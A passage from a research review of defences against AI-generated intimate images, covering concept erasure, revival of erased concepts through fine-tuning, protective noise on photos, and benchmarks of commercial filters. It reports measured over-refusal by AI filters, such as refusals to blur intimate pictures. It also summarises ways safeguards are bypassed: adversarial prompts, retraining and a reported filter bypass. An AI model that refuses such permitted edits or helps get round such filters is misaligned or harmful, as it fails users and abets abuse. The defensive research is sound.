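Text-based training can also become less dependent on exact words. In *Unlearn in Context*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) observe that a concept occupies a region of the text encoder's output rather than a single point. When they added moderate noise to the encoded phrase "a photo of Church", the unmodified model still drew a recognisable church 75% of the time, compared with 86% without noise. An erasure that targets one phrase can therefore miss the rest of the region.

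Their method, Diversified Unlearning, puts the concept into many ordinary contexts. To erase an actor, a developer would usually train the model to treat his name like a neutral phrase such as "a man". With this method, the developer instead puts the name into a set of short descriptions, such as the actor waving, and trains the model to respond to each as it used to respond to a man waving. Both descriptions include waving, so the training signal concentrates on the actor's identity. The researchers used 20 such sets of prompts per concept.

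Methods that calculate new weights directly need a different version, because erasing whole descriptions would also erase the waving. For them, the developer mixes the encoded name with encodings of related phrases:

mixed encoding = 0.999 × name + 0.001 × related phrase

and adds the related phrases to the list of things to preserve. A larger share of the related phrase hardly improved the erasure and did more damage to pictures of other people.

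Diversified Unlearning made EAP more resistant to attacks that add noise during generation, the same class that Lu and colleagues used. After EAP alone had erased ten celebrities, such an attack brought their likenesses back with an average recovery score of 39.63%. Adding Diversified Unlearning lowered the score to 14.94%, compared with 13.55% for EAP alone without an attack. The score is a vision-language model's rating of how much the pictures resemble the celebrities, not the share of attempts that succeeded. Diversified Unlearning also helped EAP preserve other people, whose resemblance score rose from 15% to 51%.

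For nudity, the gains were smaller and depended on the test. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet detections fell from 355 to 172 for EAP and from 39 to 26 for ACE. Against three versions of an adversarial-prompt attack, EAP's failure rate fell from 46–54% to about 40%, which is still too high for an effective block.

### Defences for editing models

ACE is one of the few erasure methods whose developers had editing in mind. It trains the model's response to the erased word in the usual way and also changes the unconditional prediction, for which the target is

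new unconditional prediction = old unconditional prediction + η × (prediction with the concept − old unconditional prediction)

This moves the unconditional prediction towards the concept, because guidance pushes the picture away from the unconditional prediction. In the earlier example, the network predicts 0.20 with a blank prompt and 0.30 with the concept. Suppose a bland editing instruction gives 0.22. Before the change, guidance at g = 7.5 produces 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.02 = 0.35. With η = 1, the unconditional prediction becomes 0.30, and the result is 0.30 + 7.5 × (0.22 − 0.30) = −0.30, so the picture moves away from the concept even though the concept isn't in the instruction.

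But this method makes the concept more likely wherever the unconditional prediction outweighs the conditional one. Wang, Wei and colleagues reduce this risk with a correction based on related concepts. VisualErase avoids it by training the unconditional prediction in the opposite direction, towards the picture without the concept.

In the test with cartoon characters, ACE lowered the similarity score of edited pictures from 0.308 to 0.274, while the other methods stayed at 0.300 or above. This is a real reduction, but the score remained well above the 0.175 that ACE reached for pictures generated from text. For nudity, the paper's main text reports numerical results only for generation and illustrates editing with example pictures.

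Work on current editing models has barely begun. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation* introduces the Unified Visual Safety Regulator, a defence that works during generation and does not change the model's weights. The developer first records how the network represents exposed body parts in a couple of sample pictures. As a new picture forms, the program compares each piece of it with these records and marks the pieces that resemble them. It then joins the marked pieces into a region, weakens the influence of the text prompt and the uploaded picture on that region, and strengthens the influence of the safe areas around it.

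On FLUX.1 Kontext, this method reduced the number of edits with nudity from 402 to 151 in the harder test and from 175 to 46 in the easier one, with almost no effect on harmless edits. It did far better than any erasure method in the comparison, but more than a third of the failures in the harder test remained. It is more like a filter than erasure, and someone who runs the open-weight model can leave it out.

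Among methods that do change the weights, *ForceForget* (2026) reports that its erasure still works well when the model starts from a picture instead of pure noise. The method adds a small safety component to the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion models, and it does not fit FLUX without modification. Yang, Li and colleagues wrote in 2026 that theirs was the only effective defence for editing with FLUX's kind of architecture.

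Very few of these experiments resemble how people make NCII. Most used Stable Diffusion 1.4 without any uploaded photograph. The test on FLUX.1 Kontext used an instruction-based editor, but its nude input pictures were AI-made. Researchers have good reason to avoid a direct test on photographs of real people, since it would produce the very images that the block should prevent. They could instead use photographs of consenting adults, or a harmless stand-in like the glasses in the experiment by Creţu and colleagues. For instance, they could erase hats from an editing model and count how often it still puts one on a person in an ordinary photograph.

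## Experiments in which the weights can be changed

Most of the experiments so far left the erased model's weights unchanged. But people who download a model often train it further to teach it a face, a product or a drawing style. This fine-tuning can change the same weights that the erasure altered.

### What survives a download

*HOSE* (2026) lists three safeguards for the Stable Diffusion models: the data filtering in version 2.0, a text classifier that screens requests, and an output checker. Only the data filtering still has an effect when someone runs the model without the accompanying software. Developers also attach licences that forbid harmful use, but Zheng and Yeh (2023) point out in *IMMA* that users can ignore a licence as easily as they can remove a filter.

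Independent tests suggest that newer open-weight models have the same problem. Yang, Wu and colleagues ran an Alibaba editing model on their own machine, and it blocked none of their requests. In tests by Yang, Li and colleagues, Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 Kontext left nudity in hundreds of pictures that already showed it.

### Harmless training can undo an erasure

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, tested whether erasure survives training on other subjects. They took versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which various methods had erased a concept, and trained each on ten other concepts in turn, starting with the most closely related. They used 50 AI-generated pictures per concept and showed each one eight times, for a total of 4,000 picture showings per model. When the erased concept was golf balls, the other concepts ranged from golf clubs to piano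 keyboards, and a classifier screened out training pictures that contained a golf ball.

After the full course, the model treated with Erased Stable Diffusion drew recognisable golf balls in 54% of the pictures meant to show them, up from 0%. For dogs, the share rose from 18% to 100%. Erasure with Unified Concept Editing held up much better, with the share rising only from 1% to 11% for golf balls and from 0% to 5% for dogs.

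For nudity, the researchers used prompts from I2P and five erasure methods. The table shows how often a classifier detected nudity.

| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Before further training | After training on ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 95% | – |
| RECELER | 0% | 61% |
| MACE | 16% | 70% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 24% | 73% |
| Selective Amnesia | 64% | 94% |
| SPM | 72% | 73% |

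The share rose for all five methods, although SPM had removed little nudity to begin with. *The Illusion of Unlearning* still counts RECELER and MACE as not revived. Its criterion for revival also requires pictures to match their prompts nearly as well as the original model's do, and the pictures from these two methods did not. That criterion is too lenient for intimate images, because a nude picture that ignores the rest of the prompt can still do harm.

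George and colleagues chose the training concepts for nudity the same way as for golf balls, so the earliest ones were presumably close to nudity. This makes the table weaker evidence about training on wholly unrelated concepts. But *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) had already reported that training on randomly selected celebrity pictures could bring back an unrelated erased concept.

A likely reason is that erasure methods check only the developer's final weights. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that weights very close to the safe ones may still produce unsafe pictures. Later training moves the weights in whatever direction improves the new pictures, which may also reverse part of the erasure.

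### Users who mean no harm

In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) call someone who weakens a block this way an "unintentional attacker". A customer might ask a company to adapt its model to beach photography or classical sculpture, and neither the customer nor the company would notice that the model could generate nudity again.

Researchers applied eleven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5, then trained the resulting models on between 1,000 and 50,000 harmless pictures. They used two programs to check the output for nudity, violence and other unsafe content, and converted the change in unsafe output into a robustness score, where higher is better. The scores are useful only for ranking, because the published formula gives 0.5 when nothing changes, while the reported scores go up to 1.0.

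| Method | All weights retrained, general pictures | Small add-on trained, general pictures | All weights retrained, non-English captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| STEREO | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

AdvUnlearn did well against adversarial prompts but was one of the two least stable methods. Unified Concept Editing, which RECE refines, was among the most stable, although adversarial prompts often defeat it. A block that resists adversarial prompts can therefore be easy to remove by further training, so developers have to test against both.

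The damage is also hard to notice by checking only image quality, because quality as measured by FID improved for all eleven methods after the harmless training. On Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3, Unified Concept Editing again held up better than Erased Stable Diffusion.

*Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) notes that many companies keep a model's weights private but train it on a customer's pictures, and that this training can also weaken the model's safeguards. It proposes putting the safeguard in a separate module, which the company detaches before training and reattaches afterwards. This seems well suited to a hosted service, but the user of an open-weight model can leave the module off.

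### Keeping the erasure out of the way

Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, add a short hardening stage after erasure. The developer picks a few harmless concepts that look like the erased one, such as pearls and eggs for a golf ball. The model processes prompts for these concepts while a program records the inputs to each layer. For each layer, the program finds the main directions in which the inputs vary, enough to cover a chosen share of the variation, such as 70%. It then builds a matrix P that picks out those directions. For a model treated with Erased Stable Diffusion, the erasure training continues for another 100 steps, with the covered part removed from every update:

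update used = update − update × P

If P covers the first of two directions, an update of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

This could work because training on a picture changes a layer mainly along the directions of the inputs that the picture produces there. If the erasure lies in directions in which similar-looking pictures produce little input, training on those pictures should mostly leave it intact. However, the procedure restricts only the developer's own 100 steps, and a user who trains the model later does so without the matrix. Aladawi and colleagues nevertheless write that the method guarantees that later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure.

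The tests covered Van Gogh's style and golf balls, but not nudity, and used up to 500 harmless pictures in ten stages, much like the course by George and colleagues. After hardening, a classifier recognised Van Gogh's style in at most 28.6% of pictures, just under the 30% threshold for counting it as revived. Golf balls came back at the fourth stage instead of the first, but when the developer chose other sports balls instead of lookalikes, golf balls came back at the second.

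Meta-Unlearning, an earlier defence, simulates attacks in advance and makes related harmless concepts break down if someone tries to relearn the erased one. Its strengths were the opposite of the newer defence's, as it kept golf balls from returning but not Van Gogh's style. It took about two hours instead of six minutes.

For nudity, the lookalikes would presumably be pictures of swimwear or bare skin. Hardening with those might help the block withstand harmless training on pictures of people, but would probably do little against someone who trains on nude pictures, since these produce inputs that the lookalikes do not cover.

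### Training against future training

IMMA, the method of Zheng and Yeh, prepares the model for deliberate misuse. It alternates between two steps. In the inner step, the program plays the part of a user who fine-tunes the model on the unwanted concept. In the outer step, it changes the starting weights so that this fine-tuning goes as badly as possible:

choose the weights θ that maximise the error on the unwanted concept after fine-tuning from θ

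To save time, the inner step takes only one training step per round, continuing from the previous round.

Zheng and Yeh tested IMMA on models from which Erased Stable Diffusion had removed one of ten objects. They briefly fine-tuned the models on 20 pictures of the removed object. A classifier then recognised the object in 45.5% of the images from the ordinary erased models, but in only 2.2% of those from the models with IMMA. IMMA also made the models much worse at producing the other nine objects, whose recognition rate fell from 70.6% to 49.3%.

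The benefit of IMMA was smaller for nudity. After fine-tuning on 50 nude pictures, the erased model produced 40% as much detected nudity as the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 without IMMA, and 20% as much with it.

ResAlign, the method of Li and colleagues, also simulates later training, but includes harmless training and many different settings. It minimises

harm now + α × change in ordinary pictures + β × (harm after simulated training − harm now)

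The harm score is high when the model predicts the noise in unsafe pictures well, so lowering the score resembles the gradient ascent that Lu and colleagues tested. α and β set how much the other two terms count.

In each round, the program draws some training data and settings at random, fine-tunes a copy of the model and measures the harm. It then has to work out how a change to the starting weights would have altered that result. Doing this exactly would mean storing and retracing every training step. ResAlign instead assumes that fine-tuning ends near where it began, at the weights θ′ that minimise

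training error at θ′ + |θ′ − θ|² / 2γ

where a smaller γ keeps θ′ closer to the start. With this assumption, the program needs only the final weights and a short calculation that it repeats five times. It averages the results from several simulated users before it updates the model.

Li and colleagues show that the extra term is roughly a penalty on curvature, which measures how sharply harm rises around the chosen weights. In one dimension, a small random shift raises harm on average by half the curvature times the average squared shift. With shifts of 0.1 in either direction, a curvature of 200 gives a rise of 1, while a curvature of 2 gives 0.01. This explains why the method might protect against accidental damage. The approximation gives less reason to expect protection against deliberate retraining, which can move the weights a long way in a direction the attacker chooses.

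In the ResAlign paper's experiments, ResAlign preserved safety better than earlier methods across many datasets and training methods, and it remained effective when the later training data included some harmful pictures. An earlier defence, *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*, performed much worse in the same experiments. It improved only slightly on ordinary erasure and noticeably reduced the quality of harmless pictures.

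### Choosing the weights again at every step

Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, describe TRUST, which changes only the weights that contribute most to the unwanted concept. The model first draws the concept, and the program calculates how strongly each cross-attention weight affects the match between the picture and the prompt. It selects the weights whose influence exceeds

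average influence + 2 × standard deviation

and updates only those. Because the most influential weights change as training proceeds, TRUST selects them again after every update. One version reduces the number of influential weights, while another reduces how strongly the noise prediction depends on them. Both also train on harmless pictures to preserve the rest of the model's abilities.

Training is necessary because the selected weights do not hold the whole concept. The model still drew dogs after the researchers switched off all 14 weights they had identified for dogs.

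TRUST did very well against adversarial prompts. An attack that computes its prompts from the model's own weights succeeded 1.2% of the time against TRUST, 21.1% against AdvUnlearn and 79.7% against unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5, as measured by NudeNet.

The researchers then trained the erased model on 349 real nude pictures for 30 steps. On the I2P prompts, the share of output that a detector flagged as sexual rose from 0.27% to 0.38%. They call this recovery negligible, which is accurate for that amount of training.

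### What a larger budget might do

The tests of these defences differ too much for a ranking, but the table shows that most of them involved little later training. The last two columns give the share of pictures in which a classifier found the concept, except in the IMMA test on nudity, where they give the amount of nudity relative to the original model. The figures for Projected Gradient Unlearning and Meta-Unlearning are the highest at any stage.

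| Defence | Later training | Concept | Without the defence | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Gradient Unlearning | Up to 500 harmless pictures | Van Gogh's style | 71% | 29% |
| Projected Gradient Unlearning | Up to 500 harmless pictures | Golf balls | 75% | 40% |
| Meta-Unlearning | Up to 500 harmless pictures | Van Gogh's style | 71% | 35% |
| Meta-Unlearning | Up to 500 harmless pictures | Golf balls | 75% | 23% |
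| IMMA | 20 pictures of the object | Ten objects | 46% | 2% |
| IMMA | 50 nude pictures | Nudity | 40% | 20% |
| TRUST | 349 nude pictures, 30 steps | Nudity | Not reported | 0.4% |

The TRUST result is the most impressive in the table and also the hardest to interpret. Mansi and colleagues do not report how the same 30 training steps affect a model treated with another erasure method. Li and colleagues cite studies in which as few as 20 steps on harmful pictures largely restored what other methods had erased, so TRUST may well be a real improvement. But the simulated attacker trained for only 30 steps, fewer than the 60 to 100 that TRUST needs to erase nudity.

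Nobody appears to have published a longer test of TRUST. Alam and colleagues compared eleven methods, but did not include TRUST, IMMA or ResAlign. A long enough attack would probably succeed, because fine-tuning can teach a model things it never knew, such as the new cartoon character that Creţu and colleagues used. An erased model is unlikely to be harder to teach than one that never saw the concept, unless the defence also damages its ability to learn.

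A curve showing how much of the concept returns after 30, 300 and 3,000 retraining steps would be more useful than a single pass or fail. A defence that lengthened retraining from minutes to weeks would stop many individuals, but it would still be fragile, because one person who finished the retraining could share the weights with everyone else.

### Changing the photograph instead

Once an attacker has a working model on a private computer, the developer can no longer do anything, but the person in the photograph can still alter it before posting it. A program adds noise that is too faint for people to notice and is designed to make an editing model fail on the picture. The technique resembles the attacks on classifiers that randomised smoothing guards against, except that here the potential victim uses it.

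Most methods find the noise by starting with a zero or small random change to the picture, then repeatedly adjusting it in whatever way they calculate will most disturb the editing model. They do this hundreds of times, keeping each pixel close to its original value. The methods disturb different parts of the model. PhotoGuard makes the encoder represent the picture incorrectly. DiffusionGuard causes a large error in the first denoising step that carries through the later steps. AdvPaint disrupts the attention calculations that connect parts of the picture to each other and to the words. DiffVax instead trains a separate network that produces the noise in one pass.

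Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) found in *BODYBENCH* that nobody had tested these methods against the creation of intimate images. Their developers had mostly tried harmless edits, such as putting a person in front of a new background. An abuser instead keeps the face and setting and replaces the body. The researchers therefore tested all four methods on 648 AI-made pictures of clothed adults, so that no real person was involved. They used the older open-weight editing model that the methods were designed for.

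Their main score adds two measurements of the edited picture, whether NudeNet detects an exposed body part (0 or 1) and how much skin is visible (0 to 1):

defence score = 1 − (detection + visible skin) / 2

A score of 1 means the edit produced no nudity. Each method requires knowing in advance which area of the photograph the attacker will change. When the researchers specified exactly the right area, AdvPaint scored 0.95, compared with 0.49 for unprotected pictures. PhotoGuard scored 0.33 and DiffusionGuard 0.42, so pictures protected by either method came out more sexualised on average than unprotected ones. DiffVax scored 0.64, but with clearly visible noise.

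The person posting a photograph cannot know which area someone will later edit. As the mismatch between the expected and the edited area grew, AdvPaint's score fell to 0.74, then 0.46 and finally 0.28. Such mismatches arise in ordinary editing, so an attacker can weaken the protection without trying to.

PhotoGuard, DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint did lower the similarity between the edited face and the original, as measured by a face-recognition program, from about 0.6 to between 0.1 and 0.25. This could reduce the harm if people also failed to recognise the victim. But noise that confuses one program can easily confuse another, and classmates or colleagues may still recognise the face.

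The study also helps explain why earlier results looked better. Developers commonly measured how much the protected edit differed, pixel by pixel, from the unprotected one, but an edit can differ in colour, pose and background and still show a nude body. Across all the tests, two such measures correlated only weakly with the defence score (−0.16 and −0.18).

Qiwei and colleagues do not conclude that protection of this kind is impossible, and AdvPaint's best result supports them. However, a protection tailored to one model may not work on newer ones, and attackers can process a picture to weaken the noise. The noise also does not protect photographs that are already online or that someone else takes. Zheng and Yeh raise a more basic objection, that protecting images one at a time leaves the work to the people who need protection instead of the companies that release the models.

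## Benchmarks of the filters around commercial systems

A company that offers only a hosted model mostly avoids the problem of retraining, and it can refuse to sexualise a photograph even if no one has added protective noise to it. OpenAI, for example, blocks such requests mainly with filters around the model.

Filters have practical advantages over erasure. They don't change the generator's weights, so a strict nudity filter doesn't make the generator worse at drawing swimmers, although it may block some pictures of them. A check of the finished picture can catch nudity that came from the starting noise or the uploaded photograph rather than the prompt. A company that learns of a new bypass can change a filter within hours, without retraining the generator.

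### What each layer does

In OpenAI's Images 2.5 (system card dated September 2026), a language model checks each request first. OpenAI described this layer in Images 2.0 as a set of text classifiers. A language model should handle unusual wording better because it can consider the meaning of the whole request.

Image classifiers then screen the pictures users upload. This stops people from editing photographs that are already explicit, but it helps little when the photograph shows a clothed person, as the source photograph for NCII typically does.

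For that case, OpenAI relies on its combined check of the photograph and the instruction. The same model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, also checks the finished picture. OpenAI trained it to reason about a user's intent and the company's content policies. OpenAI (2025) described a monitor of this kind when it added image generation to GPT-4o.

A service can also use what it knows about the account. Since 2025, OpenAI has tried to limit what users can create if it believes they are under 18. Its cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 mention account suspension only in connection with biological misuse, although the company may well suspend accounts over sexual images too.

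### Combining imperfect filters

Suppose a service has three layers, and each misses 10% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%, or 1,000 in every million. If all three miss the same requests, the second and third layers add nothing, and 100,000 in every million get through.

Even a partial overlap in what the layers miss removes most of the benefit of combining them. Suppose half of each layer's misses come from one kind of request that no layer detects, and that this kind makes up 5% of all requests. The layers stop nearly everything else, but about 50,000 in every million requests still get through, 50 times as many as if the layers' errors were independent. Improving detection of other requests would hardly reduce that number.

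A company's own rules could easily give all its filters the same blind spot for intimate images. If the rules define sexual content mainly as nudity, every layer that applies them will tend to miss sexualised pictures of clothed people. Using one model for several checks, as OpenAI does, may make those checks more likely to miss the same images.

Independent errors between layers reduce the number of harmful requests missed but increase false alarms. If each of three layers wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests and the errors are independent, the service blocks 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% of them. If all three layers block the same harmless requests, the service blocks only 2%. Ideally, the layers would miss different harmful requests but wrongly block the same harmless ones, which is hard to arrange.

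OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives enough detail to check how much the errors of two real layers overlap. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce many kinds of forbidden pictures, including violent and sexual ones. A grading model judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide whether the picture broke its rules. It then worked out which layers would have caught each violation. The table covers the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons and uses tools before it draws. The row on independent errors is calculated from the other figures.

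| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations that the image layer caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violations that the prompt layer caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violations that both layers missed | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Expected misses if errors were independent | 2.9% | 12.0% |
| Undetected violations, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

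In standard mode, the image layer missed 12.7% of the violations and the prompt layer missed 22.8%. If their errors were independent, both layers would have missed 2.9% of the violations (12.7% × 22.8%). They both missed 3.9%, which suggests that their errors overlapped modestly. The prompt layer missed 31% of the violations that the image layer also missed, compared with 22% of those that the image layer caught. In thinking mode, the two layers' errors were almost independent.

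Both layers caught a smaller share of violations in thinking mode, yet the final result was about the same. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn a harmful request into a harmless picture, so there were far fewer violations to catch. Those that remained were probably less blatant, which would explain why the filters missed a larger share.

This is fairly good evidence that adding a second layer helps, at least against a fixed list of prompts. It is weaker evidence that the layer helps against an attacker who keeps adjusting a request to find a version that every layer misses. The figures also depend on the grading model. If it misses the same unsafe pictures as the filters, the card counts those pictures as safe.

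### OpenAI's results for sexual content

OpenAI again used prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, and the card for Images 2.5 reports the results by type of content. The table shows the results for sexual content for the main model (Sunburst), its other version (Flare) and the previous generation.

| Model | Harmless picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
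| Images 2.5 Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |

OpenAI notes that none of the differences in the rate of unsafe pictures shown is statistically significant, so the last column does not establish steady progress. All the percentages fit a test with 193 prompts, in which one, two and four unsafe pictures got through. One failure in 193 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

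Safety depends on the filters much more for sexual content than for anything else in the test. The main model produced harmless pictures for 77.0% of prompts across all categories, but for only 10.4% of the sexual ones. The filters seem adequate. Excluding the prompts that gave harmless pictures, they missed about 0.6% of the sexual prompts and 4.7% of prompts overall. But the low rate of harmless pictures for sexual prompts also means that the model itself would do little to stop someone who got around the filters.

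None of these figures is a failure rate for NCII. The card puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" into a mixed category, along with religious satire, attempts to bypass safeguards and requests based on images. In that category, 1.64% of prompts produced an unsafe picture that the main model's filters did not stop. The card has no separate result for sexualised edits of ordinary photographs, the figure that would matter most to a potential victim.

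Even a small failure rate can let through many images. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its tools. If one request in 10,000 sought a forbidden sexual image and 0.52% of those succeeded, about 2,000 such images would get through every week. The real number could be very different, because the one in 10,000 is an assumption and OpenAI's test prompts were harder than ordinary requests.

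### An outside test of editing services

Yang, Wu and colleagues built the test set EditSafetyBench for *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* to test editing services from the outside. It contains 660 pictures, half of them safe and half unsafe, spread evenly over 11 categories such as violence, hate and sexual content. Half of the pictures in each group are AI-made. The researchers made 5,940 pairs by combining every picture with the same nine instructions, so any difference in how a service treats two pictures must come from the pictures.

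Three instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness. Three asked the service to reduce a risk, for example by blurring sensitive details. The other three openly asked for something unsafe, in general terms. The researchers recorded only whether the service returned a picture, not what the picture showed, so a request counted as allowed may have produced something harmless.

They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini and Alibaba's hosted Qwen editor, plus the open-weight Qwen model behind that editor. The table shows the share of requests each system blocked. For the hosted Qwen editor, this includes requests rejected with an unexplained error. The last two rows cover all nine instructions, three of which were unsafe.

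| Requests | Gemini | GPT | Qwen, hosted | Qwen, open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe instructions, any picture | 87.1% | 81.6% | 7.2% | 0% |
| Neutral edits of unsafe pictures | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Harmless and risk-reducing edits | 14.0% | 11.5% | 4.7% | 0% |
| All edits of unsafe sexual pictures | 75.6% | 85.2% | 61.9% | 0% |
| All edits of safe pictures in the sexual category | 34.8% | 39.6% | 4.1% | 0% |

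Gemini and GPT reacted mainly to the wording of the instruction, a pattern Yang and colleagues call "text-aware, vision-blind". When the instruction was unsafe, the picture made almost no difference. Gemini allowed 13.1% of these edits on safe pictures and 12.7% on unsafe ones, and GPT allowed 18.5% and 18.3%. When the instruction was neutral, an unsafe picture raised the share of blocked requests by 14 to 16 percentage points.

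GPT reacted inconsistently even to words. It always refused the instruction to add unsafe content, but it allowed another of the three unsafe instructions in 33% of cases, although a moderation tool gave the two texts the same risk score. The consistent refusal is reassuring because that instruction is closest to what someone making NCII would ask for. However, Yang and colleagues suspect that GPT was reacting to particular words and not to the meaning. If so, it may accept the same request in different words.

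It is debatable whether a service should refuse a neutral edit of an unsafe picture. The harmful content already exists, and brightening a violent news photograph may hurt nobody. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but count refusal as the better outcome, because a service could otherwise help improve and spread harmful pictures. The case for refusal is stronger with intimate images, since a sharper picture makes the victim easier to recognise.

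### Sexual pictures and ordinary photographs

The services were much better at detecting unsafe pictures when the pictures were sexual. Gemini blocked 75.6% of all edits to unsafe sexual pictures, and GPT blocked 85.2%. These figures include edits with unsafe instructions, but even if GPT blocked every one of those, it must also have blocked at least 78% of the neutral and risk-reducing edits to these pictures. The same calculation for Gemini gives at least 63%. For hateful pictures, by contrast, GPT was slightly more permissive with the unsafe pictures than with the safe ones.

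Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the maturity of programs that detect sexual images, which websites have used for over a decade. In OpenAI's own figures, the filters also missed a much smaller share of sexual content than of other content. The percentages are limited evidence because they are based on only 30 unsafe sexual pictures. The researchers also selected the pictures that OpenAI's moderation tool rated most clearly unsafe, which may have made the test easier for GPT and probably left out many borderline cases.

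A second test used 200 everyday photographs, which is closer to how abusers usually work. Gemini blocked 88.8% of the unsafe instructions, about the same share as in the first test, but GPT blocked 68.5%, down from 81.6%. The researchers think the risky themes in the main set had made GPT more cautious.

Part of the drop in blocking may be harmless, even though the service allowed nearly a third of openly unsafe instructions, because two of the three unsafe instructions concerned unsafe content already in the picture, and an everyday photograph contains none. None of the instructions specifically asked for a sexualised picture of the person.

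### Harmless edits that the filters blocked

The over-refusal rates for Gemini and GPT, 14.0% and 11.5%, combine three groups of requests:

| Requests | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral edits of safe pictures | 10.6% | 6.8% |
| Risk-reducing edits of safe pictures | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| Risk-reducing edits of unsafe pictures | 20.2% | 20.5% |

Both services refused about a fifth of the requests to make an unsafe picture safer. For sexual pictures, GPT must have refused more than half of these requests. It blocked 230 of the 270 edits to sexual pictures, and only 180 of the 270 had neutral or unsafe instructions, so it refused at least 50 of the 90 attempts to blur, cover or otherwise tone down the picture. A person who wants to censor an intimate picture of herself before showing it to the police could be refused too.

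These groups also affect the comparison with everyday photographs, for which over-refusal fell to 3.6% for Gemini and 0.7% for GPT. The everyday set has no unsafe pictures, so the fair comparison is with the averages of the first two rows, 10.9% for Gemini and 7.0% for GPT. The drop is still large, which suggests that safe pictures with a risky theme, such as medical or beach scenes, are much more likely to trigger a refusal than pictures of everyday scenes like kitchens.

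Most people would rarely notice a wrongful refusal rate of 0.7%. But if the same rate applied to everything people ask for, at 4 billion images a week, filters would wrongly refuse roughly 28 million requests weekly.

### One model with and without its filters

Alibaba's open-weight model blocked nothing, so all of the hosted version's blocks presumably come from the software around it. The overall block rate was only 6.8%, but that software blocked 61.9% of unsafe sexual pictures. Those blocks made up nearly half of all its blocks on unsafe pictures.

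Yang and colleagues' figures for the hosted version fit a filter on pictures better than the basic text filter they suggest in one passage. With unsafe pictures, the hosted version blocked 12.0% of neutral edits, 11.0% of risk-reducing edits and 12.3% of unsafe edits, so the wording hardly mattered. With safe pictures, it blocked only 2.1% of unsafe instructions.

This is nearly the reverse of the pattern at Google and OpenAI, and it is poorly suited to preventing NCII. A filter that reacts to explicit uploads but ignores instructions will accept an ordinary photograph whatever edit the user requests, unless another check catches the result. The test showed no sign of such a check, but it can't rule one out because nobody examined the images the service returned.

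### Newer models

The models in EditSafetyBench are no longer the newest. Google announced a later one, Nano Banana 2, in early 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November 2026, several versions after the small model that Yang and colleagues tested. Companies can also change the filters around an old model without renaming it, so repeating the test today might give different results even with the same four systems.

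In October 2026, security researchers at White Circle found a fairly consistent way to get nude images past the filters of recent OpenAI and Google models, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026). This is compatible with the low failure rates in OpenAI's cards, because a fixed set of test prompts measures how filters handle attacks the company has thought of. One new method that works reliably can matter more than the average over hundreds of old ones.

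### Repairing a picture instead of refusing it

When an output check finds a problem, the service can try to remove the unsafe part and return the rest of the picture instead of refusing. In *SafeEditor*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this for any text-to-image generator. They argue that people judge whether a picture is safe by looking at it, and that a prompt that sounds dangerous often leads to a harmless picture. A filter that rejects the prompt refuses these cases needlessly.

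SafeEditor takes the prompt and the finished picture, and writes out reasoning about whether the picture breaks a set of content rules. If it does, SafeEditor makes an edited version that is meant to stay close to the original and checks it the same way, repeating the process until a version passes.

To create training examples, the researchers used Stable Diffusion 3.5 to generate images from 27,253 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o checked each image and rewrote the prompt if it found a problem, and Stable Diffusion then generated a new image. This continued for up to four rounds.

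The researchers then compared SafeEditor with four filters. GPT-4o first labelled which pictures were safe, and the table shows how many of these each method wrongly rejected. The prompts came from I2P, a set of 200 sexual prompts, and OVERT, the collection by Cheng and colleagues that includes harmless requests that sound risky.

| Method | Checks | I2P | Sexual prompts | OVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
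| LatentGuard | Request | 29.3% | 24.7% | 16.8% |
| GuardT2I | Request | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| LlavaGuard | Output | 16.9% | 15.0% | 10.5% |
| ImageGuard | Output | 37.7% | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| SafeEditor | Output, with repair | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

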